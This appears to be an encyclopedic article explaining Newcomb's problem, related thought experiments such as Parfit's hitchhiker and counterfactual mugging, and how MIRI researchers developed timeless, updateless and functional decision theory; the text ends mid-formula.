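# Newcomb's problem to counterfactual mugging: the thought experiments behind timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

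## Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In the problem, you must make a choice that someone has already predicted with high accuracy, and your reward has been arranged according to that prediction. Four later cases vary the idea: the twin prisoner's dilemma, Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took such cases as evidence that both standard theories of rational choice are wrong. They proposed timeless, updateless and functional decision theory as replacements.

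In Newcomb's problem, you face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to one-box. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time. As Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Nozick gave no figure and wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. He also made both boxes opaque.

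### Two ways to work out what a choice is worth

Both standard theories have the agent maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act:

V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × value(outcome)

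If you take one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, she very probably foresaw that, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause. Your choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, so CDT uses the same probability p that the box is full for both choices. Taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. You can reach the same conclusion without p, because two-boxing dominates one-boxing. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one.

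The predictor need not be anywhere near 99 percent accurate for the theories to part ways. Let R be her accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. EDT favours one box when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which comes to R > 0.5005. A forecaster who beats a coin by a twentieth of a percentage point is enough. With prizes in the ratio of ten to one instead of a thousand to one, the threshold is still only 55 percent. Intuition does not follow the formula so closely. Nozick presumed that at 60 percent everybody would take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts it, and notes that several philosophers have been content to discuss the problem at 90 percent.

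### The argument for both boxes

Dominance fails as a guide whenever the act influences the state. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give the example of an extortionist in a car park who credibly offers to spare your windshield for $10. If the windshield ends up whole, you are better off not having paid; if it ends up broken, the same is true. So you keep your $10, and come back to a $1,000 repair. Two-boxers therefore restrict the principle to states that the agent knows she cannot influence, and call the restricted relation causal dominance. Their standard argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

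1. If one option causally dominates another, it is irrational to choose the other.
2. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking one.
3. So it is irrational to take only one box.

The second premise is hard to dispute. To show how one-boxers see the problem, Schmidtz and Wright divide the states into "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", which removes the dominance. But your choice helps determine whether she was right, so those states violate the restriction.

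Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, think the first premise is false. In their counterexample, a white button and a black button each open a different box. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects you not to open, and nothing in the other. You may press with either hand. Using your right hand earns you an extra $5, but she predicts the button correctly 90 percent of the time when you use your right hand and only half the time when you use your left. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, so for either button, using your right hand causally dominates using your left by $5. Yet your expected payoff is $15 with your right hand and $50 with your left. Spencer and Wells say that a rational agent uses her left hand.

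They appeal to actual value instead of causal dominance. An option's actual value is the value of the outcome it would in fact produce. They argue that rationality requires you to take an option if you can know that it has the highest actual value and would still know this on the supposition that you take it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition. You do not know how much the two boxes hold, but you know that together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone, and you still know this after deciding to take both. The button case does not meet the condition, because once you settle on pressing white with your right hand, you have reason to think the money is behind black.

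The repaired argument is narrower and better than the old one, but it still depends on a premise that a one-boxer can reject. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends one-boxing, suggested to Spencer and Wells that what matters objectively is the value you would expect from an act if you knew every fact about which your choice gives no evidence. The contents of the opaque box are not among those facts, so one-boxing comes out ahead. Spencer and Wells reply with another example. A predictor has put $100 in whichever of boxes A and B she expects you to leave, and an envelope holds a sure $40. If the $100 is in box A, then surely box A is objectively the best thing to take, yet Ahmed's quantity favours the envelope. That seems right about the ordinary meaning of "objectively best". A one-boxer can still deny that rationality always requires taking the objectively best act when you know which one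 it is. Spencer and Wells think all sides should accept this premise, but they offer little more to a reader who does not find it obvious.

Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent one box, and 30.8 percent some other answer. Those shares exclude the 714 respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Two-boxing was much more popular among specialists. Of the 48 decision theorists in a breakdown titled *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 percent chose two boxes and 21 percent one.

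### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, you play against a psychological twin. You sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each of you knows that the other reasons the same way from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

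David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player. If we treat "your twin cooperates" as "the opaque box is full", the payoffs match in every case.

| Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | You receive |
|---|---|---|
| One box, and it is full | You cooperate, twin cooperates | $1,000,000 |
| One box, and it is empty | You cooperate, twin defects | $0 |
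| Both boxes, opaque one full | You defect, twin cooperates | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes, opaque one empty | You defect, twin defects | $1,000 |

The twin's choice plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. It is strong evidence about your choice, but you cannot influence it. Two followers of CDT each reason that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Two followers of EDT cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, as do two followers of functional decision theory.

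Lewis showed that EDT and CDT disagree even when the two players are rather poor likenesses of each other. Let R₁ be the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, and R₂ the probability that she defects given that you do. EDT favours cooperation when R₁ × 1,000,000 > (1 − R₂) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, that is, when the average of R₁ and R₂ exceeds 0.5005, which is also the threshold in Newcomb's problem.

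The smoking lesion is the standard case against EDT. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them fatal lung cancer 99 percent of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. Smoking is evidence that you have the lesion, so a simple follower of EDT abstains. But abstaining doesn't remove the lesion, and almost everyone agrees that you should smoke. Nozick gave a similar case in 1969, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. A man gives up the academic career he wants because a taste for it would suggest that he has inherited his possible father's disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that ground. Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", arguing that you can already feel the craving and that, once you have noted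 it, smoking gives you no further evidence of the lesion. Because the payoffs have the same form as those in Newcomb's problem, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a consistent agent must either take two boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain.

### A predictor who could exist

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the dispute has lasted 57 years because people do not picture the problem in concrete terms. His paper of August 2026 describes a predictor who could operate today. She sorts people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and finds out what share of each category takes one box. Suppose that 80 percent of the population belong to a category in which 5 percent one-box, and the rest to a category in which 55 percent do. She predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random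 13.9 percent of the larger one. She will then be right about 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers, far above the 50.05 percent needed for the conflict to arise.

To learn those shares, she has to deceive people. Answers to a hypothetical question predict behaviour poorly, so she puts a sample of people in front of real boxes and fakes the evidence of her accuracy. She repeats this with different claimed accuracies until she finds one she can actually achieve, and from then on she tells participants the truth. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar on a small scale in 1992. They told 40 participants that a computer program, which did not exist, had predicted their choice from their earlier answers; 65 percent took one box. A simple rule based on those earlier answers would have been right about 70 percent of the time, though Neal warns that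 this figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices.

Self-knowledge is a greater obstacle. If you know your category and how the predictor treats it, you already know the odds that the box is full before you choose. Your choice then adds no evidence, and EDT and CDT both favour taking two boxes. Neal shows that you should still trust the predictor's advertised accuracy if you don't know your category, or if you know it but have no information that distinguishes it from the others. He concedes that real people's private knowledge might spoil the set-up in practice, and claims only that one can easily imagine it working.

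In this setting Neal takes both boxes, and he defends the choice with an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population and fills every opaque box if most people would take only that box. You know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80 percent or 20 percent. If you think you are typical, your choice has an 80 percent chance of matching the majority's, so a follower of EDT takes one box. Yet everyone faces the same contents, and every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. The correlation comes from shared causes, perhaps genes or books from the same shops, much as it comes from the lesion in the smoking case. The predictor who works by category relies on a larger and less clearly understood set of such causes. Neal argues that if you knew exactly what they were, you would take both boxes whatever they turned out to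 be, so you should also take both without knowing.

A one-boxer will resist that last step. Ahmed has answered a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock. He says that learning the causes changes the problem, because your act is then no longer a symptom of what is in the box, and that assuming this makes no difference amounts to assuming that EDT is false. Neal replies with an altered smoking lesion, which affects the decision rule people use, so that no craving reveals it. Here a follower of EDT would apparently pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion, and then smoke regardless of the answer. Neal finds this clearly irrational. Many readers will agree, but a committed follower of EDT can accept the charge without contradicting herself.

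Accuracy of 99.99 percent is another matter. Some people's choices will turn on whether an old memory surfaces while they deliberate, or on whether their pencil breaks, and statistics about other people cannot capture that. Neal concludes that the predictor would have to measure your brain in detail and simulate your thoughts, surroundings included. No present technology comes close, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a human being. (A program on a digital computer is easy to copy exactly, but he treats an AI's choice as a separate problem.)

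Suppose that such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind hold. While you deliberate, you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you are the person, taking only one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. At even odds, the causal gain from one-boxing is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. A follower of CDT therefore takes one box, and the two theories agree. This agreement does not depend on the copies always making the same choice. Neal calculates that if the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the best plan is to take both boxes at random about one time in 6,000, which gains an expected eight cents over always taking one box.

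This result depends on the simulated you caring what the real you receives. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, but for an agent who didn't, CDT would again favour taking both boxes. He also grants that someone who might be a simulation no longer knows that the real boxes are already full or empty, and that on a strict reading this is not Newcomb's problem. It is also unclear how accurate a predictor can be using statistics alone. Most of his examples of predicting from categories are 70 or 80 percent accurate, which leaves it uncertain whether the 99 percent predictor of the usual story would need to simulate people.

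Neal favors defection in the prisoner's dilemma. His players are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who know little about how the other makes decisions. Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts the choice of any other embezzler of the same type. It is therefore not a prediction about Alice in particular, and the case resembles the impersonal version. If such people are paired at random from one population, cooperators end up with $1,000 less than defectors on average. Neal accepts that cooperators may do better if people belong to groups with different habits and are paired only within their own group, but Alice cannot choose her group. He attributes the remaining discomfort with defection to moral feelings about players who, by assumption, care nothing for each other.

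This analysis is harder to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's exact twins, who are not two strangers from one population and cannot suppose that either is the exception. A follower of CDT still defects, because each twin knows which of the two she is and cannot causally affect the other's choice. But the comparison between cooperators and defectors paired at random does not apply, since a defector never meets a cooperator among exact twins.

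## Paying after the outcome is known: Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

A follower of EDT gets rich in Newcomb's problem because she cannot see into the opaque box, so her choice is evidence about what is in it. If she could see inside, her choice would tell her nothing new, and she would take both boxes, as a follower of CDT does. In three other cases, the agent knows the outcome before she chooses. In Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb, she already knows she has the large benefit when she decides whether to give up a small sum. In counterfactual mugging, she knows she will never get it. Followers of both theories refuse to pay in all three cases, and on average they do worse than people who would have paid.

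### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the original story, from *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver is a stranger. He promises the stranger a great reward for a lift, payable when they reach his home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he is "never self-denying", meaning he will not knowingly act against his own interests. He knows that paying would be worse for him once he is home. The stranger can tell that he would not pay, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

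Parfit thinks the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get him home, because you cannot decide to do something you know you will not do when the time comes.

Later authors made it a matter of life and death. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, payable from a cash machine in the city, and count death in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000. The driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If she is equally accurate about honest people and liars, the prospects are:

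- People who would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- People who would not pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Being someone who would pay is worth $979,010, but that doesn't change how a follower of either theory decides at the cash machine. A follower of CDT notes that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Payers are far more likely to reach the city, but a follower of EDT already knows she is there, so she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and nothing if she doesn't. Both can foresee this reasoning while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay.

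### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, you can see into both boxes before you choose. The idea predates Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), to which it is usually attributed. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes a variant from a paper by Gibbard and Harper that first appeared in 1978. In that variant, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well.

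There are now two versions of transparent Newcomb. In the version from Drescher's book, as Yudkowsky (2009) describes it in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, the predictor puts the million in box B only if she expects you to take that box alone whether you see it full or empty. She errs 1 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher but use a less demanding rule, under which the predictor fills the box if she expects you to take it alone when you see it full, whatever you would do if it were empty.

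You can respond differently to a full box and an empty one, so you have four possible policies. The table uses the names from *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* and shows what each policy earns on average if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

| Policy | Yudkowsky and Soares's rule | Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer: always takes box B alone | $990,000 | $990,000 |
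| Conformist: takes box B alone if it is full, both boxes if it is empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Two-boxer: always takes both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Rebel: takes both boxes if B is full, B alone if it is empty | $10,010 | $10,010 |

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the conformist does best. Under Drescher's rule she does slightly worse than the two-boxer, and the only way to get rich is to be ready to take only the box you can see is empty and leave the $1,000 behind. A perfect predictor would never show a one-boxer an empty box, but a predictor that errs 1 percent of the time will show one to 1 in 100 of them. Giving up $1,000 for an empty box is much harder to accept than declining an extra $1,000 when you can see a million.

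Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes when they see the million, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find box B empty. One-boxers in the ordinary problem ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene observes that in the transparent problem, someone with a third theory can ask followers of EDT the same question. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, however, called people who take one box in the transparent problem "insane".

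Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, transparent Newcomb has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. Add $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert story. Riding and paying becomes $1,000,000, riding without paying becomes $1,001,000, and dying becomes $1,000, which is what you get by taking both boxes when B is empty. The average for paying rises from −$10,990 to $990,010, and the average for not paying rises from −$990,000 to $11,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which policy is better. Even so, many people would pay the driver but take both boxes.

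Drescher's rule has no such counterpart. The driver would have to rescue only people who would pay her $1,000 whether she rescued them or left them to die.

### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker has already had her ride when she pays, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) you are asked to pay without having received anything. Omega, the name used for the predictor on the forum LessWrong, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what you would have done.

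Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. But the coin has landed. Paying now would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one, so followers of CDT and EDT both keep their $100. Updateless theories recommend paying, because their followers judge the policy by its value before the toss.

Nesov adds conditions to rule out the easy reasons for handing over the money. You will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot benefit you in future offers. You also didn't know about the game until after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. Finally, the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically all the branches of reality described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics. Otherwise, you might pay for the sake of a version of yourself in another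 branch who collects the $10,000.

A commenter on his post offered a more everyday comparison. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and one of the last two tickets is the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Do you owe Bob $100? Several people thought so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend, and you may want him to do you similar favours again. We also aren't told that he would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Willingness to repay Bob is therefore weak evidence that you should pay Omega.

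Another commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar bargain in 2007, from Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. Travellers in ancient Greece meet either a beggar or a god each day. They may give the beggar a penny. The god gives a traveller a gold coin if, and only if, she would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions to maximise expected value now, and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. The structure is the same as Nesov's, but these travellers are on the road every day, so the generous ones soon receive gold, while Nesov's agent gets only one toss and loses it.

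### Precommitment

Nesov notes that if you had known about Omega's game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing to pay. After tails, you would then pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Followers of CDT and EDT would sign such a contract. They would also bind themselves to pay the driver, or to leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb, if they could do so before anyone predicted their choice.

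Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the contract should be unnecessary, because if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Binding yourself takes foresight and often money. An agent who does what she would have bound herself to do gets the same rewards without needing either. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent who follows the correct theory should approve of following it, whereas a follower of CDT who expected such problems would want to change herself so that she no longer followed CDT in them.

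Yudkowsky's 2009 post applies this to a version of Nesov's case with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. An agent who expected to face many such problems would alter herself to agree to pay, so agreeing is the only reflectively consistent answer. The argument is less direct in Nesov's own version, where the agent did not expect the offer and will never receive another. To be prepared, she would have needed to resolve to honour every bargain she would have accepted beforehand, including those she had never imagined.

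Some defenders of CDT, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational person may want to bind herself to an act that she would otherwise be right not to perform. Parfit had already agreed that, if what matters is how your own life goes, it would be rational to make yourself trustworthy before meeting the driver, but he argued that it does not follow that keeping your promise in the city is rational.

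Parfit supports this with a story in which a robber threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe. The robber will probably kill them all whatever Parfit does, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and ending its effects while the robber was in the house would have been irrational. But what he does while drugged, such as begging the robber to kill the children he loves, is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

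One could answer that, of everything the drug made him do, only refusing to open the safe was useful, and that this refusal was perhaps rational after all. Parfit's story of two people on a desert island is harder to answer in this way. One of them has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and has enslaved the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, and his master, who can see that he believes it, stops making threats. Then one day the master forgets about this belief and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and both die. Parfit says that acquiring the belief was worth the small risk, but that refusing to give up the coconut was irrational.

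This is aimed at what *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* calls a common background assumption on LessWrong, that it is rational to act on the dispositions you would wish to have. But people who hold that assumption can accept the consequence, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in a similar blackmail case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000, but normally approaches only people she expects to pay. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that you should refuse even after the letter arrives, when refusing will cost you the $1,000,000.

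Both sides therefore agree about which disposition is worth having, but disagree about whether its merits extend to an act you know will turn out badly. This is easy to overlook in the hitchhiker problem, because the act costs only $1,000 and the person who pays is alive thanks to her disposition, whereas on the island the act ends two lives and gains nothing.

### The value of information

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for receiving information, because she could always ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT breaks this rule in transparent Newcomb. If she can't see into box B, she takes only that box and expects $990,000. If she can see into it, she takes both boxes and expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, as long as the predictor took it into account.

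This is awkward for EDT but not for CDT. A follower of CDT takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she loses nothing by seeing the contents. The argument also doesn't favour taking one box over taking two. Greene discusses a related principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that if you can tell that one option would look best to you whatever the missing information turned out to be, you should choose it now. A follower of EDT violates this in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because she takes only one box while knowing that she would want both whatever she saw inside. But as Greene notes, the principle requires only that you choose the same way in the ordinary and transparent problems, so always taking two boxes satisfies it as well as always taking one.

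### A rival predictor

Paying Omega looks good before the toss, but that depends on who else might have turned up. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival called No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives you $10,000 if it works out that you would have refused to pay $100 if Omega had asked.

Let p be the chance that you meet the rival, and 1 − p the chance that you meet Omega and its coin. The two policies are then worth:

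- Paying Omega when it asks: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refusing: p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy only if p is below 4,950 / 14,950, or about 33 percent, the point at which the rival is nearly half as likely as Omega. You might also have met a third predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would have paid. If that predictor and the rival are equally likely, their effects on the choice cancel out.

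One reply in the discussion was that you need only commit to paying in exactly the situation Nesov described, but the rival rewards people for refusing in exactly that situation. Another reply was that once Omega is standing in front of you, you know that you have not met the rival, so p is zero. But this doesn't explain why you may use that knowledge and not the knowledge that the coin landed tails. The $4,950 calculation assumes you know you are dealing with Omega but not how the coin landed. Nesov's agent was never in that position, because she learned both facts together. If she reasons from before she knew either, she needs odds for every predictor she might have met, which the story doesn't include.

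### A symmetric coin

Contributors to LessWrong later proposed a version of counterfactual mugging in which the result doesn't depend on luck. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and people who would refuse either way gain nothing. This is a problem for the view that, once you know how the coin landed, what you would have done otherwise doesn't matter, because people who act on that view always end up poorer in this game than people who pay.

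However, you earn the $10,000 because you would have paid on tails, not because you pay $100 on heads. Suppose you would pay on tails but refuse on heads. If the coin lands heads, you keep your $100 and still receive $10,000, so you do better than someone who pays on both sides. If it lands tails, you lose $100. The case therefore favours paying on heads only if your answer on heads has to match your answer on tails.

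Paying on heads and paying on tails may well go together, since the result of a coin flip seems a poor reason to decide differently. But in that case, if the coin lands heads, your paying is evidence that you would have paid on tails, and therefore that you are about to receive $10,000. A follower of EDT can pay for that reason alone, much as she cooperates with her twin in the prisoner's dilemma. In Nesov's original she has no such reason, because she can no longer win anything.

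One proposed fix is to charge $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that an agent who would pay one sum would not automatically pay the other. People who would pay both still gain $9,900 or $9,800. But an agent who thinks about the two sums in the same way will probably give the same answer to both, and her payment will again be evidence that the $10,000 is coming.

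## How MIRI used the cases: timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

MIRI's researchers came to these cases through artificial intelligence. A program that can rewrite its own code can switch from CDT to another theory, whereas a person who regrets following CDT can do little about it. In his July 2009 post, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such a program would soon drop CDT if it expected to face problems like Newcomb's. Designers who want to know how the program will later make decisions therefore need a theory that it would keep.

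*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that follows CDT and is about to be copied and made to play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If the program leaves itself unchanged, both will defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, both will cooperate and get 2 each. The rewrite causes the better result, so CDT itself favours making it.

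Soares and Fallenstein argue that letting the program find a better theory for itself would fix only part of the fault. If it can rewrite itself only after it has been copied, each copy will treat the other's choice as causally separate from its own and see no reason to change. The same reasoning leaves the program open to blackmail. Suppose a researcher who holds its original source code can release a virus that will cost it $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and he will release the virus only if the code shows that the program would pay. The program still has time to rewrite itself so that it refuses, but this cannot change the original code. A program that follows CDT and expects blackmail either way would decline the rewrite, and might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

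A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent following it would not want to change herself to follow another. In his 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky concedes that no theory passes this test in every imaginable situation. Suppose a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. If you could change how you make decisions, you would. Yudkowsky therefore applies the test only to fair problems, in which everyone who makes the same choice gets the same payoff, regardless of how they chose.

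### Timeless decision theory

EDT also fails the test. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives you one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with a $1,000,000 prize. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and comes with nothing. You then choose an ice cream, and eating vanilla earns you $1,000. In the past, 90 percent of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it.

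After drinking the soda, a follower of EDT values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. If she could commit to a choice before drinking, that choice would not be evidence about which soda she would get. Vanilla would then be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she would commit to eating vanilla.

A follower of CDT eats vanilla without needing to commit to it in advance, but she would commit in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both one box and vanilla. He put the two problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem, and three of them chose that combination, which neither standard theory recommends. Four friends are weak evidence about how people in general decide.

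The predictor, unlike the soda, works out what you will decide. To represent this, Yudkowsky starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't worked out which. You could inspect every part of both machines and still not know which number they will show, yet you would be confident that they will show the same one. An ordinary causal diagram cannot represent this, because it implies that once you know the complete physical state of both machines, you can learn nothing more about one screen by seeing the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the answer to the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen.

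Timeless decision theory (TDT) also treats your decision as the output of a computation. You work out what you would expect to receive from each possible output and choose the best. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and your act both depend on that output. When you imagine taking both boxes, you also imagine that the opaque one is empty, so you take only the opaque box. You cooperate with your twin because she is running the same computation. The soda doesn't depend on the computation's output, so you eat the vanilla ice cream.

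In a 2009 post, Yudkowsky lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. The driver's decision depends on what you would do at the cash machine, so if you suppose that you refuse to pay, you must also suppose that she left you in the desert. But he admits that he had no general theory that recommends paying in counterfactual mugging.

The two cases differ in what you have observed. The hitchhiker has observed her own rescue, which depends on her decision, so supposing a different decision changes whether she is rescued. The coin in counterfactual mugging doesn't depend on anyone's decision. If you take as given that it landed tails, you can't get the $10,000, and paying only costs you $100. Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no formal way to derive a decision in one state of knowledge from what would be best in another.

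### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a way to do this the following month. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a program, S, whose input consists of all its memories and observations. S treats the world as a larger program that runs S at certain points. For each output it could give on its present input, S works out how the larger program would run, then chooses the output with the best average result. It never uses its input to revise the probabilities of different worlds. Forum members came to call the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT).

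Dai illustrates it with a short program for counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for the $100 on heads instead of tails. S starts with $100. On heads, the program subtracts $100 if S agrees to pay. On tails, it adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would have agreed on heads. With a perfect predictor, the program gives these final balances:

| What S does on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
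|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses | $100 | $100 | $100 |

S therefore pays, although its input shows that the coin landed heads. It uses that input to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, and still counts the balance it would have after tails. Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect, because paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving the $10,000 after tails by more than one percentage point.

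Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn from experience. An urn starts with five red and five white balls, and S must state the probability that each ball drawn will be red. S has to do well on average over every order in which the balls could come out. Its best strategy is to look at which balls have already gone and give the proportion of red among the rest, just as an agent that updates would.

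This first version chooses an output only for the input that S has actually received. In February 2010, Dai revised it so that the agent chooses a whole policy. Transparent Newcomb shows why this can matter. Suppose the predictor errs 1 percent of the time and follows Drescher's stricter rule, filling box B only if it predicts that you would take B alone whether it is full or empty. If you see a full box but expect that you would have taken both boxes had it been empty, then, averaged over what you might have seen, taking one box is worth $10,990 and taking both is worth $11,000, so you take both. If you see an empty box and expect that you would have taken both had it been full, taking B alone is worth $10,010 on the same average, and taking both is again worth $11,000. Choosing one act at a time can therefore lead you to settle on always taking both boxes, whereas comparing whole policies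 leads you to always take one, which is worth $990,000.

Soares and Fallenstein argue generally for choosing policies. An agent who does so can always adopt the policy of acting as if she had updated, so she never does worse than an agent who updates, and she can do better because the updating agent cannot always follow the best policy. This is true if you judge agents by their average result over everything they might have observed. Someone who has just lost Omega's coin toss can still ask why that average should matter to her now.

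### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, combines these ideas in a form that is easy to compare with CDT. Its central notion is subjunctive dependence: when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even if neither has ever affected the other. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies what a calculator shows, her writing depends on the sum too. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

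Both theories tell an agent who has observed x to choose the act a with the highest expected value, but they calculate that value differently:

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

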